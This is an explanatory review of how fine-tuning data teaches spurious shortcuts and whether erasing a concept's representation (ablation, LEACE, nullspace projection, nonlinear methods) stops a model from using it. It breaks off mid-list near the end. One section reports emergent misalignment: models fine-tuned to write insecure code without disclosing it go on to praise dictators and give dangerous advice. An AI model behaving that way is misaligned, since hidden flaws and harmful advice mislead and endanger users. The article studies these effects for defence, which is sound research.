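# Spurious correlations in fine-tuning data, and whether removing a concept's representation stops a model from using it

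## How fine-tuning data teaches unintended rules, and the proposal to remove a concept

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the data and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general. A model trained on such data can learn a shortcut, a rule that relies on the spurious correlation instead of the feature its developers intended. Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, is especially prone to this. The way people choose the examples can correlate the right answers with features they never meant to teach, such as the gender of the people described, a political slant, or the character of the apparent writer.

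One proposed remedy is to find the part of the model's internal state that represents the unwanted feature and remove it. Researchers expect the model to then stop using the feature, but some of the assumptions behind this expectation are not obvious.

### Two rules that fit the same biographies

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 online biographies in English, covering 28 occupations, and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built a deliberately flawed training set from these biographies, using only male professors and female nurses.

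A classifier trained on that set is meant to predict profession. But "answer professor when the text describes a professor" and "answer professor when the text describes a man" give the same answer on every training example. Both rules therefore have the same training loss, and more data of the same kind would not favor either one. Which rule the classifier learns depends on something other than the labels, such as which feature is easier to read from the text.

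Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It got the profession right 61.9% of the time. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Those two figures are enough to work out how it did on each kind of person. Write *a* for its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and *b* for its accuracy on female professors and male nurses, where a wrong answer about profession is a right answer about gender:

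(a + b) / 2 = 0.619 and (a + 1 − b) / 2 = 0.874

The solution is a ≈ 0.99 and b ≈ 0.245.

| | Professor | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| **Man** | In the training set. Both rules answer "professor". About 99% correct. | Not in the training set. The profession rule answers "nurse", the gender rule "professor". About 24% correct. |
| **Woman** | Not in the training set. The profession rule answers "professor", the gender rule "nurse". About 24% correct. | In the training set. Both rules answer "nurse". About 99% correct. |

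The classifier labels female professors and male nurses by gender rather than profession about three times in four, so it is less accurate on them than random guessing. Its performance on the training data would not have revealed this.

To take gender out of the text, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and words such as "she", "his" and "mrs" for all 28 occupations. For each occupation, they measured the gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised them correctly. The gaps shrank but did not close. Across three types of classifier, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its gap was 0.82 to 0.86 with the gender words and 0.71 to 0.74 without them, because other words acted as proxies for gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the deletion to a blind orchestra audition, where a curtain hides the candidate but the jury can still hear the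 candidate's shoes. These proxies are much of the appeal of working inside the model instead. If the many clues in the text all feed one internal representation of gender, removing that representation should deal with them together.

### When a correlation becomes a shortcut

Models learn to rely on only some of the spurious correlations in their training data. Here, a model uses a concept if changing the concept alone, with the task content fixed, changes the model's output. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, ran this test on classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" is associated with contradiction (an odds ratio of 2.86), but this correlation alone doesn't show whether a given classifier relies on the word. They therefore had one language model edit each input to remove a suspect cue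 while keeping the relation between the sentences, had a second model check the edit, and measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. Of ten cues, the classifier built on BERT relied on nine and the one built on RoBERTa relied on six, although both were trained on the same data. On a sentiment task, the procedure found no cues in use.

Models newer than BERT and RoBERTa have the problem too. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, put a fixed marker string in front of every negative film review in a fine-tuning set and none of the positive ones. Their instruction-tuned model classified about 88% of a balanced test set correctly before fine-tuning and about 51%, which is chance, afterwards. Its accuracy was about 83 percentage points higher on reviews where marker and sentiment agreed than on reviews where they disagreed, which works out to a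 little over 90% against a little under 10%. The training labels were correct, and the reviews still carried sentiment that the model could already read, but fine-tuning taught it to rely on the marker instead.

Sun and Troitskii present a perfect marker as an extreme case, but they also found gaps of this type after fine-tuning on four ordinary datasets, where the shortcuts were mentions of identity groups in toxic comments and word overlap between pairs of texts. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on data in which a sentence's grammatical template was tied to its subject area. The 13-billion-parameter version answered 94% of questions correctly when template and subject matched and 40% when the template came from another subject. The 1-billion version's accuracy fell about as much, from 93% to 42%.

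However, a spurious pattern in fine-tuning data does not always lower accuracy. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained 162 variants of Llama 3 models with a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the data. Accuracy often fell at the higher level, but it barely changed in several settings and rose in some arithmetic tasks. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a shortcut forms in each case.

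### An unintended persona

A model that writes text can learn an intended behaviour and an unintended one together, whereas a classifier can give only one answer when two rules conflict. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were always in Spanish and always in capitals. The model learned both patterns and applied them to unrelated prompts.

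In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant supplies code with security holes and does not mention them. The resulting models praised dictators and gave dangerous advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This is called emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Its measured rate depends on the questions asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. Fine-tuning on correct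 advice did not produce it.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which they kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose such as a security course. Models fine-tuned on this version did not become broadly misaligned.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the educational fine-tuning and found almost no misalignment in GPT-4.1 on the standard questions. But when they reworded those questions to resemble the training requests, by mentioning preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%. In Nadaf's replication on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the educational framing did not reduce misalignment in the judged answers. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and models trained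 on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. The educational framing largely prevents the effect in the large models where Betley and colleagues found it.

### The curator as common cause

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal graph to explain why the framing matters even when the code is the same. In the graph, the intent of whoever curated the data determines both the task in each example (write vulnerable code) and the persona behind it (someone hiding the flaws on purpose). Task and persona have no necessary connection, but they occur together in every example because they share a cause, and fine-tuning treats the dataset as a single signal. The same explanation fits the biographies, where the common cause is the sampling rule of Marks and colleagues, which fixed profession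 and gender together.

The account also explains why the damage spreads. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues write a model's response *y* to a prompt *x* as a mixture over the personas *p* that it might adopt:

P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) · P(p | x)

In the original model, the probability of each persona, P(p | x), varies with the prompt. A question about software security makes an engineer more likely, and a child's question makes a teacher more likely. Every fine-tuning example comes from one persona, so training shifts P(p | x) towards that persona for prompts on any topic. If the curator's intent is changed to teaching, the favoured persona becomes an educator, whose answers to unrelated questions are harmless. Tan and colleagues interpret the control in a similar way: a request for teaching material explains the bad code without malice. They also produced the effect deliberately. Adding the instruction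 "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts gave a model that often wrote in capitals but answered in English when the instruction was absent.

It is less clear how much of emergent misalignment the common-cause account explains. Nadaf compared the first optimiser step of fine-tuning on insecure code with the first step on the same code in its educational framing. The insecure version pushed the model further towards misaligned answers in 69% of the groups of test prompts, so the implied intent does make a difference. But that difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared. The 7.1% rate that Dubiński and colleagues found is also hard for the account to explain, since a model that had simply taken on an educator's persona should be at its most harmless when someone asks for help with a class. The account seems right as a description of the data, but it is incomplete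 as a theory of what the model does with the data.

### From a concept to a direction

To remove a persona or a gender from a model, researchers first need to locate it. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of numbers. The Qwen model that Nadaf studied has 48 layers, and each vector has 5,120 entries. Each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. A direction is a unit vector in this space that researchers take to represent a concept. The further an activation extends along the direction, the more strongly they take the concept to be present. Several directions together span a subspace.

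Two common ways to look for a concept's direction are to train a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled examples to predict a concept from activations, and the weights of a linear probe point along a candidate direction. An SAE is trained without labels to reconstruct activations as a sparse combination of many learned features, called latents, each with its own direction. Someone then has to work out what each latent represents.

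Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They found a "toxic persona" latent among those that had become more active. Adding its direction to the activations of ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from those of the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open-weight models, where adding a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text that matched the features and retrieved stories about villains and domination. These results suggest that fine-tuning amplifies a persona the model had already learned from ordinary human writing, which is encouraging for the proposal to find and remove it.

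Many of the relevant experiments fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank change to each weight matrix. "Low-rank" means the change acts through only a few directions, which makes it easier to inspect.

Ablation is the removal itself. For an activation *h* and a unit vector *v* it computes

h′ = h − (h·v)v

The dot product h·v measures how far the activation extends along *v*, and the formula subtracts that much. If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). Because v·v = 1, the new activation always satisfies h′·v = 0, so a later computation that uses only the component along *v* gets 0 for every biography. For a subspace, the formula becomes h′ = h − VVᵀh, where the columns of *V* are orthonormal directions that span the subspace. Researchers can apply the formula at one layer or at many, either when the finished model generates text or on every forward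 pass during fine-tuning.

It helps to see what the subtraction does to some other direction *w*:

h′·w = h·w − (h·v)(v·w)

If *w* is at right angles to *v*, then v·w = 0 and the ablation changes nothing along *w*, so any trace of gender there remains. If the two directions overlap and the model reads the profession from *w*, the ablation disturbs that reading, and the disturbance grows with the overlap.

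### The argument for ablation

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe and then criticise the proposal to use labels to find the direction of the unintended concept and ablate that direction from the residual stream. The claim that this stops a model from using the concept and leaves the model useful requires six premises.

1. *The concept lies in a linear subspace of the activations.* Ablation can only subtract along straight lines. The steering results for personas support the premise, but they show that a direction can bring a behaviour about, which is weaker than showing that the concept lies wholly along it.

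2. *Researchers can find that subspace from the data they have.* In the set of male professors and female nurses, the labels for gender and the labels for profession are the same labels. A probe for one is a probe for the other, and its direction may mix the two in any proportion.

3. *What they find covers every encoding of the concept.* A pronoun, a first name and membership of a women's association all indicate gender, and a model need not represent all of them along the same direction.

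4. *Later layers do not rebuild it.* Ablation at one layer clears *v* at that layer. A later layer can combine whatever clues remain and write the concept back into the residual stream.

5. *Further training does not encode it anew.* As long as the spurious correlation stays in the data, a model can lower its training loss by relying on it, and gradient descent may find another route. This premise matters only if training continues while the ablation is in force or after it.

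6. *The task survives the removal.* Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object on this point that the original model may rely on the concept for legitimate parts of the task, and their own method blocks new reliance on the concept without deleting it. The worry is a practical one. When Nadaf ablated a persona subspace throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment disappeared, but so did the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach.

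The argument fails if any of these premises is false. The premises are not independent, because ablating more directions makes it more likely that the removal covers every encoding of the concept, but also more likely that it removes part of what the model needs for the task. If a premise is false, the model may still have stopped using the concept, since the ablation may happen to remove whatever the model was relying on, but the ablation alone is no reason to think so. Testing this requires changing the concept in the input, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the output changes.

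## Present, recoverable and used: what erasing a concept guarantees

Ablation guarantees only that the activation has no component along *v*, not that the model no longer uses the concept. People often conflate three claims about a concept. It is *present* in the activations if they carry information about it, *recoverable* if a given kind of predictor can recover it from them, and *used* if the model's output depends on it.

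A concept such as gender is present if the activations follow a different distribution for, say, men and women. It is recoverable if a given predictor can extract it from the activations. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, note that activations could in the worst case hold a concept the way an encrypted message holds its text, which a reader can't recover without the key. Neither presence nor recoverability shows that the model uses the concept, which is what matters for a shortcut.

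### Predicting a concept without using it

Suppose a test set holds biographies of 1,000 professors, of whom 900 are men, and 1,000 nurses, of whom 900 are women. A classifier that gets every profession right will answer "professor" for 900 men and 100 women, so someone who sees only its answers can guess gender correctly 90% of the time. Yet changing the gender in a biography while keeping the profession fixed never changes the answer, so the classifier does not use gender. Its activations must predict gender at least as well as its answers do, because the answers are computed from them. Changing the activations so that they predict gender with only 50% accuracy would therefore make the classifier get some professions wrong.

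*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example from grammar. In its toy language, the verb "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. One coordinate of the activation encodes grammatical number and another encodes the verb. Deleting the number coordinate is exactly the right intervention, but the verb coordinate still contains all 0.88 bits of information about number.

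A model can also use a concept that its answers don't correlate with. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, and a classifier answers "yes" only for male professors and female nurses. Half the men and half the women get a "yes", so the answers carry no information about gender. But changing the gender in any biography flips the answer. Correlation can therefore mislead in both directions, so a claim that a model does or doesn't use a concept needs a counterfactual test.

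Experiments on real models show that a probe can recover a concept even when using it would not help with the model's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. For one encoder, a probe still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the encoder was trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When the encoder started with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61%.

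In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a grammatical property by removing it from the last layer's activations and measuring how much worse BERT's predictions became. In this setting, BERT could see the words it had to predict. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
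|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe recovers phrase starts easily, but removing them does no harm, so this part of BERT seems not to need them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process them in an earlier layer. Part of speech does seem to matter. The dependency result is almost impossible to interpret, because deleting any 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations ruins the model. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal.

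Removing a property also removes whatever correlates with it, which weakens this kind of test. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining the output layer. Word accuracy recovered fully for part of speech, to 97.3%, but only to 73.8% for dependencies, so removing dependency information had also removed other information.

### Iterative nullspace projection

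Elazar and colleagues removed these properties with a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had introduced, called iterative nullspace projection. It finds directions by training classifiers:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations. Its weights give a direction *w*.
2. Project every activation onto the nullspace of *w*, the set of vectors at right angles to it. This is the ablation formula with *w* scaled to length 1. The classifier now gives every example the same score.
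3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and project again. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class, and return the single projection that removes every direction found.

One round is rarely enough, and a small example shows why. Suppose activations have two coordinates, averaging (1, 0) for men and (−1, 0) for women. Within each group, the first coordinate has variance 1, the second has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The averages differ only in the first coordinate, but the second still helps a classifier because it predicts some of the noise in the first. For normally distributed groups, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (2, −1).

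Removing (2, −1) moves the averages to (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4). They still differ, so a second classifier succeeds and the method removes its direction too. The method has then removed both dimensions. Removing only (1, 0), the direction in which the averages originally differed, would have been enough.

Nullspace projection also removes more directions than necessary in practice. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) tested it on BERT's activations for the biographies of De-Arteaga and colleagues. A linear classifier recovered gender 99.3% of the time before projection and 99.0% after one round. Reaching chance required removing about 100 directions, and by then accuracy on professions had dropped from 79.1% to 71.9%. Their own method, R-LACE, searches directly for the projection that makes the best linear predictor perform as badly as possible.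 It brought gender to chance by removing a single direction and left profession accuracy at 78.9%. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) got comparable protection on word vectors from one projection along the difference between class averages, where the original method had used 35 rounds.

Nullspace projection also fails more seriously when the concept and the task are correlated. Even when it works, it only prevents linear predictors from recovering the concept. On word vectors, 35 rounds of projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still got 85.0%.

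### Equal averages and the smallest edit

The goal that these methods share has a name, guardedness. Activations guard a concept against a class of predictors if no predictor in the class does better with the activations than without them. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, measure the shortfall as

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

Here *X* is the activation, *Z* the concept and *V* the class of predictors. H_V(Z) is the lowest average log loss that predictors in *V* can reach without the activation, and H_V(Z | X) is the lowest they can reach with it. The concept is guarded up to ε if the difference is below ε. If *V* contained every possible predictor, this difference would be ordinary mutual information, and guardedness would mean that the concept is not present. For any smaller class, guardedness means only that predictors in that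 class cannot recover the concept.

For linear predictors, Belrose and colleagues proved that guardedness holds exactly when every class of the concept has the same average activation. A linear predictor's average output for a class equals its output at that class's average activation. For a convex loss such as log loss, variation around that average output cannot lower the expected loss. The predictor's loss is therefore at least what it would be if each activation were replaced by its class average. If the class averages are equal, the predictor would then receive the same input every time and could do no better than a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, a small weight along the difference improves on a constant guess.

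Equal averages are the same thing as zero covariance between each coordinate of the activation and the concept label. Many transformations achieve this. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

*W* is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they have the same variance in every direction. W⁺ reverses the rescaling. *P* projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept after whitening. The formula centres the activation, whitens it, picks out the part that correlates with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from the original activation.

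For a concept with two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, it simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

where δ is the difference between the two class averages and μ is the overall average. Ordinary ablation measures an activation along one direction and subtracts along the same one. LEACE measures along Σ⁻¹δ, the direction a good linear classifier would use, and subtracts along δ.

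In the two-coordinate example with equal numbers of men and women, ablating (1, 0) turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), while LEACE turns it into (x₂/2, x₂). LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that can be predicted from the second, because that part is unrelated to gender. Ablation moves activations by an average squared distance of 2, compared with 1.5 for LEACE.

"Least change" refers to this average squared distance. Belrose and colleagues showed that the same formula minimises it for every way of measuring length that comes from an inner product, so the result does not depend on how one weights the coordinates. But even a very small edit can make the activation less useful, because it can remove a part that varies little but that the task depends on.

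### What LEACE did to gender and to parts of speech

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's last-layer representations of the biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier for the 28 occupations fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how often it recognised women's and men's occupations fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

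When they refitted the occupation classifier on the erased activations, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. Most of the gap returned even though only the linear layer had changed, not the erased activations. This can happen in at least two ways. Guardedness holds on average over the whole dataset, so a linear classifier may still recover gender among the nurses alone, as Ravfogel and colleagues had noted in 2020. The occupation classifier also picks the largest of 28 scores, which is not a linear operation.

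They repeated the BERT experiment with 18 part-of-speech tags. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions, while nullspace projection removed 360. The two methods also led to different conclusions about the model. Nullspace projection did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Because nullspace projection removed so many dimensions, it is hard to attribute its result to part of speech in particular.

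They then erased part of speech at every layer of larger language models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. The layers have to be scrubbed in order because each edit changes what the later layers receive. They fitted LEACE at the first layer, passed the erased activations to the second, fitted LEACE again there, and repeated this for the remaining layers. They measured the models' loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

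| Intervention at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace of the same size | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL, an earlier method | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Model that knows only token frequencies | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

A random edit of the same size does not do the same damage, so these models do seem to rely on part of speech. How heavily they rely on it is less certain. SAL also makes part of speech unrecoverable for linear predictors, but it does not adjust for correlations between features, and it raises the loss much more than LEACE does. Belrose and colleagues conclude that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the models' reliance. Using LEACE may also lead to an overestimate, though a smaller one, because words with different parts of speech differ in many other ways.

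### A guarantee for two classes that fails for four

Much of the early work on linear erasure assumed that erasure was safe if only a linear layer followed. The last layer of a neural classifier computes a linear function of the activations, so if gender is linearly guarded in those activations, the classifier's decision should not reveal it. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* tests this argument for log-linear classifiers, which turn linear scores into probabilities with a logistic or softmax function.

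For a yes-or-no task and a concept with two values, such as gender, if the activations guard the concept up to ε, so do the classifier's answers, under certain assumptions. The predictors in the guarded class must be thresholded, which means they give one fixed probability on one side of a linear boundary and another on the other side. The task classifier must also use such a boundary and read the guarded activations directly. Guessing gender from a yes-or-no answer means either following the answer or reversing it, so the guess is itself a thresholded linear function of the activations, and guardedness means that no such function predicts gender beyond the ε limit. In a second version of the result, based on accuracy, if the data contain equally many men and women and no linear classifier beats chance at predicting gender by ε or more, then the answer rates for men and women differ by at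 most 4ε, summed over both answers.

LEACE does not guarantee the condition this theorem requires. Suppose the activation is a single number, which is 0 for every man, −1 for nine women in ten and 9 for the tenth. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, and logistic regression does no better than a constant guess in log loss. But a threshold at −0.5 separates men from women with 95% accuracy. This is possible because equal averages rule out any gain in a convex loss, and accuracy is not convex. A task classifier that happened to put its boundary at −0.5 would leak nearly all the information about gender.

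The argument fails when there are more than two task classes. Ravfogel and colleagues give a counterexample with four clusters, one in each quadrant of the plane. For example, equally large clusters could be at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), with the concept being "man" where the product of the coordinates is positive and "woman" where it is negative. The men's and women's averages are then both (0, 0), so the covariance with the concept is zero and LEACE returns every activation unchanged.

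Now add a four-class softmax classifier whose weight vectors point into the four quadrants: α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1), for some positive α. Its scores are:

| Activation | Concept | Scores for classes 1 to 4, divided by α | Class chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Man | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | Woman | 0, 2, 0, −2 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | Man | −2, 0, 2, 0 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | Woman | 0, −2, 0, 2 | 4 |

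The classifier gives the chosen class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2α))², which is above 99% for α = 3. Classes 1 and 3 contain only men and classes 2 and 4 only women, so its choice always reveals the concept. Each score on its own averages 0 for both men and women, because the scores are linear in the activation. The concept leaks when the classifier picks the largest score, which sorts all four clusters correctly, whereas a single threshold can sort only three.

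To see whether this happens outside a constructed example, Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to erase gender from BERT's activations for the biographies. Classifiers for 15 pairs of professions then leaked little about gender, in line with the theorem. But when they trained softmax classifiers with four to eight classes to leak gender, the predicted classes recovered almost all of the gender information. This proves that leaking classifiers exist, but an ordinary profession classifier may not be one of them. The gap that reappeared when Belrose and colleagues refitted their occupation classifier suggests that ordinary training can cause some leakage.

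### Erasing against nonlinear predictors

The obvious response is to guard against a larger class of predictors, which Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to do with kernels in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*. A kernel is a similarity function that equals a dot product after a fixed nonlinear transformation of the vectors, usually into a much larger space. A flat boundary in that larger space can correspond to a curved boundary in the original space. For example, a quadratic kernel includes the product x₁x₂ among its features, and that product is the concept in the four-cluster example. They erased gender from word vectors in the larger space, then trained a network to produce vectors in the original space with the same property.

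Before erasure, predictors recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy, whichever kernel they used. Erasure usually helped against a predictor with the same kernel and settings, lowering average accuracy to 59% for polynomial kernels and 69% for Gaussian ones. But a predictor using a polynomial kernel with different settings still reached 98%, and a network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel was used for the erasure. The researchers had hoped to find one transformed space that contained the whole concept, but they found none.

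In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) introduce LEOPARD, which tries to make the whole distributions of the classes equal, whereas LEACE makes only their averages equal. LEOPARD learns an orthogonal projection that keeps *r* dimensions, and is trained to minimise a measure of the distance between the projected distributions. With the Gaussian kernel they use, this distance is zero only if the distributions are identical, in which case no predictor of any kind could recover the concept. Their stronger version applies LEACE before LEOPARD.

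This version gave the following results on BERT's activations for the biographies. Neural networks predicted both gender and profession. Chance accuracy for gender is 53.5%.

| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

This protects far better than any linear method above, but it removes 618 of the 768 dimensions and lowers accuracy on professions by 14.5 points. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because profession and gender are correlated in the data and hiding one completely means hiding part of the other. Some of it comes from restricting the method to projections. On a dataset of tweets, LEOPARD kept only 15 dimensions. Accuracy at predicting the writer's race, which the dataset infers from dialect, fell from 88.0% to 57.2%, and accuracy on sentiment fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two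 earlier methods that use nonlinear maps did better on both measures, with 53.7% for race and 73.9% for sentiment.

A milder setting can still be worthwhile. With 250 dimensions kept, an occupation classifier's accuracy on the biographies fell from 79.5% to 70.1%, and the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its gender gap fell from 0.84 to 0.13.

More recent work reduces the trade-off between protecting a concept and keeping task information, but does not eliminate it. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, reshape the activations gradually and track how much task information each step loses. Their method keeps more task information than earlier ones at the same level of protection, and it does better on activations from more capable models, which separate concepts more cleanly. *Principled Nonlinear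 Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) instead trains an encoder to produce a code that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept's value. If training achieves this independence and the reconstruction is good, the concept is guarded against nonlinear predictors.

Independence is hard to verify, though. When one probe fails to recover a concept, another may still succeed, as the kernel experiments show. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that editing activations so that no nonlinear predictor can recover the concept, while preserving other information, requires detailed knowledge of how the data was generated.

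### The later layers of a transformer

The linear guarantee covers linear predictors that read the erased activations. In a transformer, the attention and feed-forward layers that read them are all nonlinear. In the four-cluster example, a feed-forward layer would need only two hidden units to recover the concept. If they compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, −x₁ − x₂), their sum is 2 for every man and 0 for every woman. The layer can write that sum into the residual stream along a single direction. Logistic regression, which could not detect the concept before this layer, would then detect it perfectly.

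Concept scrubbing would remove the new direction before the next layer, but the layer that computed the concept could already have acted on it. Erasing the concept from the final activations doesn't guarantee that the model stops using it either, because the model then applies a softmax over tens of thousands of tokens. Guerner and colleagues applied LEACE to the final activations of two language models and measured how much information about singular and plural remained in the models' own word choices. They broke the correlation between the erased part and the rest, so that cases like "walk" and "go" would not count. About 22% of the information remained in GPT-2 large and 24% in Llama 2. They could not determine whether LEACE had found a slightly wrong direction or the models encode number partly in a nonlinear way.

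Even perfectly erasing a concept from each token's activation separately may not stop a model from recovering it, because attention combines information across tokens. Two tokens can each carry no information about gender and still reveal it together, for instance if their values agree in every man's biography and disagree in every woman's.

If all the activations at some layer were jointly independent of gender, nothing computed from them alone could predict it. None of these methods has established a condition nearly that strong for a language model, and where gender correlates with the task, meeting it would make the model worse at the task. It would also still allow the classifier that answers "yes" for male professors and female nurses. That classifier's answers are statistically independent of gender, even though changing a person's gender always changes the answer. For a transformer,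 a failed linear probe after erasure is therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses the concept. A successful probe is not much better evidence, since BERT's phrase boundaries were easy to recover but made no difference to its predictions.

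## Finding a concept's direction when the concept and the task occur together

An erasure method can only remove information that predicts the concept's labels. Developers who want to remove a shortcut often have only the fine-tuning data, and the correlation that taught the model the shortcut also distorts their estimate of the concept's direction.

### What a difference of averages picks up

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, written (task, concept). The task coordinate is 1 for professors and −1 for nurses, and the concept coordinate is 1 for men and −1 for women. The data contain equally many men and women, and a share κ of them are either male professors or female nurses.

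The men's average task coordinate is then κ − (1 − κ) = 2κ − 1, and the women's is the negative of that. The men's and women's averages therefore differ along the direction (2κ − 1, 1). If half the people fit the pattern, the direction is (0, 1), which is gender alone. If 87.5% fit it, the direction is (0.75, 1), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. If everyone fits it, the direction is (1, 1), and the professors' and nurses' averages differ along the same direction. More data with the same κ would not remove the task component.

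A trained probe might do better, because it can classify gender without using profession as long as the gender coordinate predicts gender perfectly.

### Why a probe uses task features it does not need

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely on task features even under conditions chosen to favour it. They make four assumptions:

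1. The model's encoder is fixed, and task and concept have separate coordinates. The concept coordinates are the ones that change when someone changes the concept in the input.
2. The concept coordinates alone separate the two values of the concept perfectly with a flat boundary.
3. The probe is linear, and training finds the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the largest distance to the nearest example. Logistic regression on separable data approaches this boundary if training continues long enough.
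4. Take the best probe that uses only the concept coordinates. Among the examples nearest to its boundary, the task coordinates also separate the two values of the concept.

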